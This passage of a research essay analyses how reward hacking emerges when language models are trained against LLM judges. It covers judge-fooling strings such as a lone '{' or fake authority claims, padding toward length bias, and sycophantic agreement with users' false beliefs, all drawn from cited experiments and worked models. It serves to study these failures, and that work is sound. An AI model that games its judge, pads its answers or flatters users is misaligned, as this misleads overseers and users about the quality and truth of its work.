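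The replicator equation probably understates how much rarity delays an exploit. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) and *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) both note that ordinary gradient ascent on a model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, follows a different equation. The replicator equation requires a "natural" gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in probabilities. For an exploit with share p and margin m competing with a plain answer, the two versions are:

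- natural gradient: dp/dt = m · p(1 − p)
- ordinary gradient: dp/dt = 2m · [p(1 − p)]²

The GRPO equation of Rad and colleagues has the same squared term. Under the natural gradient, an exploit that starts in one answer in a million takes about twice as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts in one in a thousand. Under the ordinary gradient, it takes about a thousand times as long. Real networks follow neither equation exactly, because an update to one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

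### A small model of a biased judge

Mattsson (2025) applied replicator dynamics to human feedback in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*. Two models each give either an aligned or a misaligned answer, and a judge picks one. Each cell of the table lists the first model's chance of winning, then the second model's.

| | Second model aligned | Second model misaligned |
|---|---|---|
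| First model aligned | a, b | 1 − ε, ε |
| First model misaligned | ε, 1 − ε | c, d |

The judge is meant to reward alignment but picks the misaligned answer with probability ε. When both models behave alike, a fair judge would set a, b, c and d to one half. Each model represents a population that mixes the two strategies, whose shares evolve by the replicator equation. The shares stop changing at five rest points: the four cells of the table and one mixture. If a, b, c and d all lie between ε and 1 − ε, only the rest point where both models are aligned is stable.

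A judge that strongly favours the second model can change this. Let a be 0.05, so that the first model wins only 5% of votes when both are aligned, and let ε be 0.1 and c be 0.5. The first model does better by giving misaligned answers and relying on the judge's mistakes, which wins it 10% of votes. The second model does best by staying aligned, so the stable outcome is one misaligned model and one aligned model.

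Mattsson states that this outcome is stable when a and c are both below ε, but the payoff table requires a < ε < c. If a and c are both 0.05, the second model can raise its win rate from 90% to 95% by becoming misaligned too, and no cell of the table is stable. The populations instead circle around a mixture in which the first model is aligned about 6% of the time and the second about 94%. Misalignment is still common under the biased judge.

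The model is simple, with two strategies and no experiments. Its bias favours one player regardless of what that player writes, whereas either player can use padding and flattery. In self-play the players are copies, so if the order of the answers doesn't matter, a, b, c and d are all one half and only ε matters. Misaligned answers spread if the judge prefers them more than half the time, which is the earlier stability condition.

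### Which exploit comes first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on which exploit appears first. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. A language model judged each answer against a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. Some such judges accept as correct a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim to be right. They tracked 14 of these patterns.

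Before training, the researchers measured how often the starting policy produced each pattern (its propensity) and how often the judge accepted it (the judge's false-positive rate). A pattern's exposure is the product of these two rates. Multiplying exposure by the 256 answers sampled at each training step gives the expected number of rewarded examples per step. In one run, the model first exploited "{", which made up 2.58% of the starting policy's answers and had a 69% acceptance rate, for about 4.6 expected rewards per step. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, at 86%, but that pattern made up only 0.56% of answers, for about 1.2 expected rewards per step.

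The original model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers. They rotated these rates so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on the judge's preferences. The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs without planted patterns.

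Exploitation took hold in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six of these runs, and the most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency, but it had the highest product of the two. None of the control runs showed exploitation within their 300 steps.

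Exposure also predicted when exploitation took hold, with each doubling roughly halving the number of steps before onset. This fits the squared equation better than the replicator equation, under which the delay would grow only with the logarithm of a pattern's rarity. Lyu and colleagues also calculated a logarithmic delay, which tracked the actual onset somewhat less closely than exposure did.

A judge with higher overall accuracy can be easier to exploit. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% compared with 93.3%). But it accepted the answer "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

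All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO explains why. When the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer receives a boost of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and over 60% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit on a hard problem was therefore often the only success in its group, and it received a boost about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem.

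Two other studies support the idea that frequency matters. Prime Intellect, an AI company, planted hidden rewards for certain keywords and found that baseline frequency can predict when such hacks emerge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models by self-play on their own verdicts about single answers, and multiplied the judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate before training. The product is much like exposure for all wrong answers together, and it ranked the settings by how far the judge's pass rate would exceed actual accuracy. In the main experiment, the pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%.

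*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial rate of hacking did not determine when hacking took over across 325 coding runs. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the point where half of their answers were hacks. The order of the problems, the number of answers sampled per problem, the learning rate and chance all affected the timing. This need not contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within one run, where the training settings are shared, while *SimHack* compared different runs. Exposure may predict which exploit comes first in a run without predicting when it would emerge in a different set-up.

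### Later takeovers

In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, one more frequent and the other more readily accepted. Training found the pattern with the higher exposure first every time, but the first exploit did not always last.

| More frequent pattern (exposure) | More readily accepted pattern (exposure) | Exploited first | Exploited later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority (3.33) | Claim of a proof (1.35) | Authority, step 60 | None |
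| Claim of authority (3.37) | Claim of a proof (0.89) | Authority, step 50 | Proof, step 70 |
| "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 50 |
| "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 170 |
| Fake system notice (1.43) | Claim of a proof (3.23) | Proof, step 60 | None |
| Fake system notice (1.55) | Claim of a proof (3.66) | Proof, step 50 | None |

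In the three runs where a later exploit appeared, it had replaced the first by step 300. The same replacement happens in the replicator equation, where a behaviour spreads only if it does better than the average, which changes during training. At first the judge accepted just over 20% of all answers, so both patterns did better than average, and the one that collected rewards faster spread first. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average approached the acceptance rate for "{", and only a pattern that the judge accepted even more often could grow.

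Early training therefore depends heavily on where the policy starts, and later training on what the judge rewards most. But training can only move to a better-rewarded exploit if the model still produces it. In the first run in the table, the judge accepted claims of a proof 90% of the time and claims of authority 61% of the time, but the model had stopped producing claims of a proof, so it kept claiming authority.

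*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also separates the discovery of an exploit from its later growth. The researchers gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus to any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model began to exploit the bonus between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature often occurred in answers that also did the task well, perhaps because training reinforced the two together. After discovery, growth depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. A rigid format, which the model produced only 66% of the time when asked, took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

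### From single answers to pairs

The judges in these experiments grade one answer at a time, so applying the results to pairwise games is an inference. The replicator equation suggests a counterpart to exposure. A behaviour's share initially grows at the rate p_i · (f_i − 1/2), where p_i is its frequency and f_i is its win rate. A feature in 5% of answers with a 55% win rate would at first gain share 2.5 times as fast as a feature in 0.5% of answers with a 70% win rate. If both kept their win rates against plain answers, the rarer feature would later overtake the more common one.

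Lyu and colleagues tested a score of this form, with the judge's average acceptance rate in place of one half. In their 24 core runs, this score ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for plain exposure.

The finding about hard problems may not apply to pairwise games. With a single-answer judge, exploits gain from hard problems because few other answers earn a reward. In a pairwise game, half of all votes are wins on every problem, so wins are no rarer on hard problems. Hard problems could still favour exploits if the honest answers to them are weak and easy to beat, but these experiments don't test that.

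Some evidence comes from a two-player game. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with the two roles competing for a judge's verdict. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer and soon won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. This differs from a pairwise preference game because the judge decided whether one solution was correct rather than choosing the better of two answers.

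### Exploits that never appear and exploits that don't last

An exploit can dominate a trained model without being part of the equilibrium. Suppose a judge prefers padded answers to plain ones 60% of the time, flattering answers to padded ones 60% of the time, and flattering answers to plain ones 70% of the time. Flattery beats everything else, so the unpenalised equilibrium contains only flattery. But the starting policy pads about 10% of its answers and flatters in only one of 10,000. With η = 1, the update of Wu and colleagues gives:

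| Round | Plain | Padded | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 55% | 45% | 0.3% |
| 40 | 14% | 82% | 4% |
| 60 | 2% | 70% | 28% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 4% | 96% |

Someone who stopped at round 40 would conclude that the judge's main weakness was its bias towards padding. If they removed only that bias, flattery could still spread.

The table is calculated as if training measured every answer's win rate exactly, however rare the answer, but real training learns from samples. If flattery starts at one answer in a million and each round samples 5,000 answers, there is a 74% chance that 60 rounds contain no flattering answer. In that case, flattery would remain the equilibrium strategy, but the judge would have had no flattering answers to reward. Flattery might still become more common if training on other answers happened to make it more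 likely.

Real training runs may fail to find exploits for the same reason. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in the two settings where their model never exploited the bonus. Finding no exploit after training is therefore weak evidence that the judge is sound, because one could still emerge in a longer run or from a starting model that produces the feature more often.

It is hard to measure in advance how likely a model is to produce a rare exploit. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* estimates this probability by steering the model towards the exploit and correcting for the steering, but its estimates early in training were too low by orders of magnitude. Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem by planting their patterns at measurable rates, so their results are strongest for exploits that a model already produces occasionally. Padding and agreement with the user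 are common in ordinary text, so training will probably find them before it finds an odd string such as "{".

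## Do longer answers win in equilibrium?

Padding is a stable strategy only if the judge's preference for length outweighs the harm the judge notices it does. But a longer answer may also win because it contains more information, and much of the evidence doesn't separate this effect from a preference for length itself.

### What judges do with extra length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences, covering general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). They used reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a KL penalty. Answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

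One study measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing answers from before and after training within each bin. Improvements within bins accounted for 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from the shift to longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. A simulated judge, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with the starting model:

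| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on the formula did about as well as training on the reward model, but a judge that simply preferred longer answers would not have produced this table. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers gave longer text than training on the formula but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the model could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive. The experiment shows that the model learned little from these reward models beyond a target length, but not that the judge prefers the longer of two otherwise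 equal answers.

Soumik (2026) tested that more directly in *Judging the Judges*, using 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The other columns are calculated from this bias, counting a tie as half a win and assuming, as in the earlier examples, a reference policy that pads 10% of its answers and a penalty of τ = 0.05.

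| Judge | Bias toward the longer answer | Win rate of the longer answer | Padding in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 72% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% | 3% |

Whether padding wins therefore depends on the judge model. With 50 pairs, the standard error of the bias can be as high as 0.14. Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favour the longer answer, but GPT-4o and Claude could both be neutral. Claude's result suggests but doesn't establish a preference for shorter answers. One passage in the paper describes all five judges as preferring concise answers, but the paper's own figures contradict this. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

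OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a newer judge, shows a weak preference for longer answers. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had it rank the answers of five versions of Llama-3.1-8B to 3,000 questions, ranking each set five times. The rankings imply 149,290 pairwise comparisons, and the longer answer won 53.7% of them. If padding alone gave that advantage, the share of padded answers would rise from 10% to 19% at τ = 0.05. But the answers also differed in content. The longer ones may have been slightly better, or the judge may have favored longer answers on some questions and shorter ones on others.

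*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, found that human judges favour longer responses too, with a bias of 12.9% compared with 17.3% for language models. If human choices are the standard, most of the models' preference for length is therefore not a flaw that longer answers exploit, though people may also overvalue length.

### The length-controlled win rate

Many training studies report results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 prompts with another model's. Raw scores on such tests can closely track answer length. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata et al., 2024) cites an early comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens per answer.

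*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's votes, with terms for the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers:

log-odds of a win = model term + instruction term + length term.

It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted chance of winning over all prompts. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In a hypothetical example, a model wins 60% of raw votes on a typical prompt, which is log-odds of 0.41, and the length term contributes 0.30 of that. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.11 and the win rate is about 53%.

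In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the correction raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, and made it harder to raise a score by writing more. How much of a padded model's advantage the correction removes depends on how well the regression isolates length. If a model's answers are longer than the baseline's by a similar amount on every prompt, the votes provide little information to separate the length term from the model term. If longer answers win because they contain more, the correction also removes credit they deserve.

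The correction also doesn't adjust for other features that often come with length. Three of Soumik's five judges favoured answers with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content, by 0.68 or more on the same scale as above. A model that formats its answers heavily keeps that advantage in the length-controlled score.

### Three rounds of self-play

Wu and colleagues came close to testing the equilibrium claim. They trained Mistral-7B by Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), using a small preference model called PairRM as the judge and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They recorded the length of its answers after each round. For comparison, they also trained the same model with DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO), which pushes the gap between the winning and losing answers towards a fixed target. The table also includes a model that Snorkel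 AI trained by repeated DPO against PairRM. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with known answers.

| Model | Length (characters) | Raw wins | Length-controlled wins | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,676 | 14.7% | 17.1% | 41.9% |
| SPPO, round 1 | 1,855 | 23.5% | 24.8% | 43.8% |
| SPPO, round 2 | 2,019 | 27.6% | 26.9% | 44.4% |
| SPPO, round 3 | 2,163 | 31.0% | 28.5% | 42.7% |
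| IPO, round 1 | 1,693 | 20.8% | 23.8% | 43.8% |
| IPO, round 3 | 2,760 | 22.5% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| DPO, round 3 | 2,189 | 23.4% | 22.3% | 32.3% |
| Snorkel | 2,736 | 30.2% | 26.4% | 36.8% |

SPPO's answers became 29% longer, and its length-controlled score rose by 11 points. Quality seems to have improved along with length, so the added length alone is not evidence of padding.

After the third round, PairRM preferred IPO's answers, which were 28% longer, to SPPO's. An equilibrium policy would have won at least half of those comparisons, so SPPO had not reached equilibrium, and its average length of 2,163 characters is not the equilibrium length. GPT-4 Turbo ranked SPPO well above IPO, with or without the length correction, and IPO also did worse on GSM8K, which is scored against known answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that IPO had exploited a bias toward length in PairRM.

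That is plausible, but the methods differ in more than length. DPO's answers were about as long as SPPO's, yet DPO had a much lower length-controlled score and the worst GSM8K result. Snorkel's answers were nearly as long as IPO's but scored far better when judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The loss function therefore affects quality through something other than length. A cleaner test would be to shorten IPO's answers without changing their content and have PairRM judge them again.

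Another result in the same paper suggests that PairRM does not simply favour longer answers. When PairRM chose the best of 16 answers from the starting model, the average length fell from 1,676 to 1,529 characters, and the length-controlled score rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. PairRM may have rejected a few rambling answers that had raised the average, but its preferences among the starting model's answers still do not explain why training made answers longer. PairRM may favour length only among answers that training has already changed, or the growth may come partly from the training methods.

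Wu and colleagues also tried a rougher estimate of each answer's win rate. Their standard method averages over five sampled answers, including the answer itself, while the K = 2 variant averages over only the best and worst of the five.

| Round | Length, K = 5 | Length, K = 2 | Length-controlled wins, K = 5 | Length-controlled wins, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,855 | 1,948 | 24.8% | 23.9% |
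| 2 | 2,019 | 1,999 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 2,163 | 1,961 | 28.5% | 28.3% |

By the third round, the K = 5 model wrote about 200 characters more than the K = 2 model. It won 2.8 points more of the raw votes but only 0.3 points more after length control, as would happen with padding. Random errors in the votes would slow the spread of padding, so the result fits the theory. But K = 2 also changes the size of the updates. Each answer ties with itself, and with only two answers that tie makes up half the average, which caps the winner's estimated win rate at 75%, compared with 90% for K = 5. The K = 2 model's answers may therefore have grown more slowly because of smaller updates rather than noise.

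Chance could also explain the difference. When Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) repeated the K = 5 training in *RSPO*, the third-round length was 2,051 characters, 112 fewer than in the original run. A difference of 200 characters between two single runs is therefore weak evidence.

The starting model also matters. When SPPO started from Llama-3-8B instead of Mistral, with the same judge, its answers grew by only 9%, from 1,899 to 2,066 characters, while its length-controlled score rose from 22.9% to 38.8%. Answers from a 70-billion-parameter "self-rewarding" model, which judged its own answers, grew from 1,092 characters after the first round to 2,552 after the third. Its raw win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but there is no length-controlled score to show how much of that gain came from padding.

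### More rounds and different penalties

Three rounds may be too few to show where length settles. Tang and colleagues continued their repeat of SPPO for nine:

| Round | Length | Raw wins | Length-controlled wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,802 | 24.0% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 2,051 | 29.8% | 29.2% |
| 6 | 2,435 | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| 8 | 2,691 | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 9 | 3,402 | 28.6% | 24.5% |

Both win rates rose through the third round. Between the third and sixth rounds, answers grew by another 19%. The raw win rate rose slightly while the length-controlled win rate fell, so GPT-4 Turbo chose the answers more often only because they were longer. After the sixth round, the raw win rate fell too, but answers kept getting longer, as one would expect if PairRM still favored length. Overfitting could also have contributed, since there were only three batches of prompts and the nine rounds presumably reused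 them.

Iterative DPO, which collects new votes on the latest model's answers before each round, can lengthen answers faster. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged 1,376 characters. After three rounds of training against the reward model Starling-RM-34B, its answers averaged about 5,600 characters. The model won 57.6% of raw votes against GPT-4 Turbo but 45.5% after length control. With a length penalty, the same procedure produced answers averaging 2,045 characters and a length-controlled score of 50.5%.

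The examples show that some of the extra text was padding. When asked why the moon is visible during the day, a model listed six factors, including lunar eclipses and equinoxes, then summarised them and went on to discuss pollution and cloud cover.

The penalty in that experiment could not keep answers short for long, because each round measured distance from the previous round's model, not the original. In the two-answer game, three rounds with a moving reference have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty. In the earlier example with a 60% win rate and τ = 0.05, the exploit would make up 45% of answers after one round and 98% after three.

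Penalizing divergence from a fixed reference should restrain length, but Tang and colleagues found that the form of the penalty matters. The usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, averages over the trained policy's answers. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference's answers and penalizes the policy for making them less likely. If the reference pads 20% of its answers, the reverse penalty on a policy that pads nearly all of them approaches 1.61, while the forward penalty grows without limit as unpadded answers disappear. A forward penalty therefore protects short answers that the reference would give.

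They added these penalties to SPPO, again with PairRM as the judge. The results after three rounds were:

| Starting model | Penalty and its weight | Length | Length-controlled wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 2,163 | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Reverse 0.5, forward 0.01 | 2,411 | 32.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Reverse 0.5, forward 0.1 | 2,286 | 35.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 2,066 | 38.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Forward 0.1 | 1,948 | 36.6% |
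| Llama-3-8B | Reverse 0.5 | 2,504 | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 2,471 | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reverse 0.1 | 2,443 | 51.8% |

The forward penalty shortened answers, as expected. The reverse penalty lengthened them on Mistral and Llama and made almost no difference on Gemma. The simple theory of the penalised game doesn't predict this, because the penalty should keep the policy closer to a reference that wrote less. The longer answers also had higher length-controlled scores, so the reverse penalty may have led training to answers that were both longer and better. These results show that answer length depends on more than the judge.

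PairRM's own verdicts show that longer does not always win even with the training judge. The Mistral model trained with both penalties, at 2,286 characters, beat Snorkel's model, at 2,736, in 55% of comparisons. It also beat the third-round SPPO model 57% of the time, which is further evidence that SPPO had not reached equilibrium. (The lengths come from AlpacaEval and the win rates from a different set of prompts.)

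### Telling useful length from useless length

Longer answers are often better, so a judge that rewards them may be judging correctly. But a preference for length that is reasonable among ordinary answers can become an exploit when training pushes it far enough. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B to choose the best of 64 answers from their final model, which increased the average length from 2,045 to 2,340 characters. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the length-controlled score also rose from 50.5% to 61.6%, so the second judge preferred the chosen answers even after allowing for length. Training against the same reward model without a length penalty, however, had increased answers to 5,600 characters.

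*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines verbosity bias as favouring longer responses even when they are less clear, less accurate or otherwise worse than shorter ones. Measuring it requires pairs in which the longer answer is not better. Besides the padded pairs, Soumik used 25 pairs that each had a complete answer and a version cut off partway. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. So Claude and GPT-4o rewarded added content but not padding, while Llama and Gemini Pro rewarded both.

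Those tests never make the judge choose between length and content. A harder test would pair a short, complete answer with a longer, padded one that omits an important point. A judge that chose the longer answer would be giving up content for length, and the size of the omission it tolerated would measure the bias.

Length bias can be measured without rewriting any answers when the correct answers are known. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 20 percentage points, regardless of how often the longer answer is right.

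A mixed test set can hide such a bias. The same paper studied a related preference for the more informative of two answers about an image. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but did only slightly better than chance when it was wrong in half of them. A developer who validated a judge on the first set would have greatly overestimated its reliability, and self-play could then fill the training data with long, informative and wrong answers.

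### When length stops growing

In the earlier model of the unpenalised game, length stops growing when padding reaches b/c, and any amount of padding below twice that beats none. Soumik's padded answers added about 1.8 times the original length, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred them. If the model holds for these judges, the best amount of padding is at least half of that, which makes the best answer at least 1.9 times the original length. For a judge like Claude Sonnet 4, the best amount of padding would be lower and could be zero.

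A penalty measured against a fixed model can stop the growth earlier if it has the right form. When Singhal and colleagues tripled their KL coefficient, the trained model's answers on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120, close to the 100 tokens before training. On Stack the length barely changed, from 257 to 250, and on RLCD it rose from 94 to 97. A cap on output length also stops growth, whatever the judge prefers. The starting answers on Stack were already near the cap, so they may have had little room to grow.

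None of these experiments shows unpenalised self-play settling at a stable length. The K = 2 model stayed between 1,948 and 1,999 characters for three rounds, but this may not be a lasting plateau. In Tang and colleagues' nine-round run, length rose by only 44 characters in the fifth round and 36 in the seventh, then jumped by 711 in the ninth.

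## Does flattery win in equilibrium?

Flattery, unlike padding, depends on who asked the question, because an answer that affirms one user's belief can contradict another's. The strategy is therefore to infer what the user believes and affirm it. Whether this wins votes depends on whether the judge shares the belief and, if not, can tell that it is false.

### A rule that depends on the user

Each prompt in a pairwise preference game has its own payoffs, so an equilibrium policy can agree with both sides of the same dispute. Models do this in practice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a result from ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social flattery, in which the model affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts, across 11 models. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran a similar test on 1,591 disputes from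 a Reddit forum, each told from both sides. In 24.6% of these disputes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini told both parties that they were not at fault.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and one answer agrees while the other corrects it. Raters who share the belief or can't check it choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and raters who know better choose it 20% of the time. (These figures are invented, as are those in the worked examples below.) If a share s of the votes comes from the first group, the agreeing answer wins with probability 0.2 + 0.5·s, which exceeds one half when s is above 60%.

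When independent raters vote, perhaps 30% of them miss the user's mistake, so flattery wins 35% of votes and dies out. When users vote on the same two answers to their own questions, nearly all the voters hold the mistaken belief, so flattery wins almost 70% of votes and is the equilibrium.

### Early evidence from raters and preference models

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) examines which features of an answer predict human preferences. The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then used the labels to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also improved that chance.

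They then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote several replies to each. For the sycophantic reply, they used whichever of 4,096 attempts a preference model rated most convincing. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored this reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare corrections gave no reasons (one reads, "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), so this result is weak evidence that the model favors flattery over truth.

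Corrections that explained the mistake usually won. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the preference model scored the sycophantic reply higher in 45% of cases. Because each prompt is a separate game, a policy choosing between only these two replies would flatter the user in those cases and correct the user in the rest.

Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not necessarily hold the misconceptions, and they had no internet access. The experiment therefore measured whether people can recognise a false argument, not whether they enjoy having their views confirmed.

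Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects. As reinforcement learning progressed, Claude 2 more often tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. When the same preference model instead picked the best of several answers from another Anthropic model, repeated mistakes about authorship became rarer.

In a harder test, a model instructed to flatter wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception, and the preference model picked one. For the hardest misconceptions, its pick was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies in those cases corrected the user.

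### Why optimisation can raise or lower flattery

Shapira and colleagues give a theorem that helps to explain such mixed results. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under a KL penalty, reward maximisation weights each of the reference policy's answers by exp(r/τ), as before. If Z is the average weight, the share of endorsing answers changes by exactly

Cov(A, exp(r/τ)) / Z,

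where the covariance is over the reference policy's answers. The same reward model can thus increase flattery from one starting model and reduce it from another.

An equivalent form is easier to use. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/τ) among the reference's endorsing answers and m₀ the average among its corrections. Then

odds of endorsing = odds in the reference × m₁/m₀.

With a strong penalty, comparing m₁ with m₀ reduces to comparing average rewards, as described earlier. A few excellent answers can outweigh the average if the penalty is weaker.

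Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with endorsing answers that all score 1 and corrections that mostly score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose 10% of the corrections score 3, and the reference endorses the user half the time. Corrections average only 0.3, so a strong penalty favours flattery, and endorsement rises to 55% at τ = 2. At τ = 0.5, endorsement falls to 15% because the best corrections dominate.

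Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let U be the fraction of the reference's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The share of endorsing answers changes by N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)). This change depends only on how the answers rank, not on the size of their scores. If endorsing answers make up 10% of the samples and always rank highest, the best of 16 endorses the user 81% of the time.

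The reward gap has to come from the votes. Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic B, which takes every pairing of an endorsing answer with a correction and averages the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, B equals the difference in average reward. If it doesn't, the difference is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the fitted model's average error on these pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.2, B must exceed 0.19, so a 55% preference for endorsement on every pair is just enough. The allowance for error is necessary: in one of their constructed examples, B is 0.32 but the fitted reward slightly favours corrections.

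The experimenters also measured the gap in public reward models. For each factual question, the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. They scored 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

Best-of-N selection then increased flattery on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its predecessor. The reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts but flattery higher on a large minority, which an average over all prompts would hide.

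### From a fixed reward to the game

The theorem's algebra does not require a fixed reward. In the penalised game, the win rate against the equilibrium policy π takes the place of r, so the share of endorsing answers changes by

Cov(A, exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)) / Z,

with Z now the average of the new weight. The covariance therefore depends on how much the opponent already flatters, and no one can calculate it from the reference's answers alone without solving for the equilibrium.

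When the penalty is strong, the earlier estimate for two answers also holds for many, because endorsing answers win half of their comparisons with each other on average, and so do corrections. If the reference endorses the user with probability p, and endorsing answers win a share w of their comparisons with corrections, the probability of endorsement changes by about p(1 − p)(w − 1/2)/τ. Flattery therefore becomes more common if w > 1/2, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model fits.

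Reward maximisation averages log-odds instead, and the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose three quarters of the flattering answers are plausible and win 70% of votes against corrections, while the rest are absurd and win 5%. Flattery wins 54% of votes overall, so it spreads in the game. But its average log-odds are −0.10, because log-odds give more weight to the heavy losses, so a reward maximiser flatters less. The results differ in this way only when τ is above about 12. With a weaker penalty, the absurd answers nearly disappear and the plausible ones spread under both methods.

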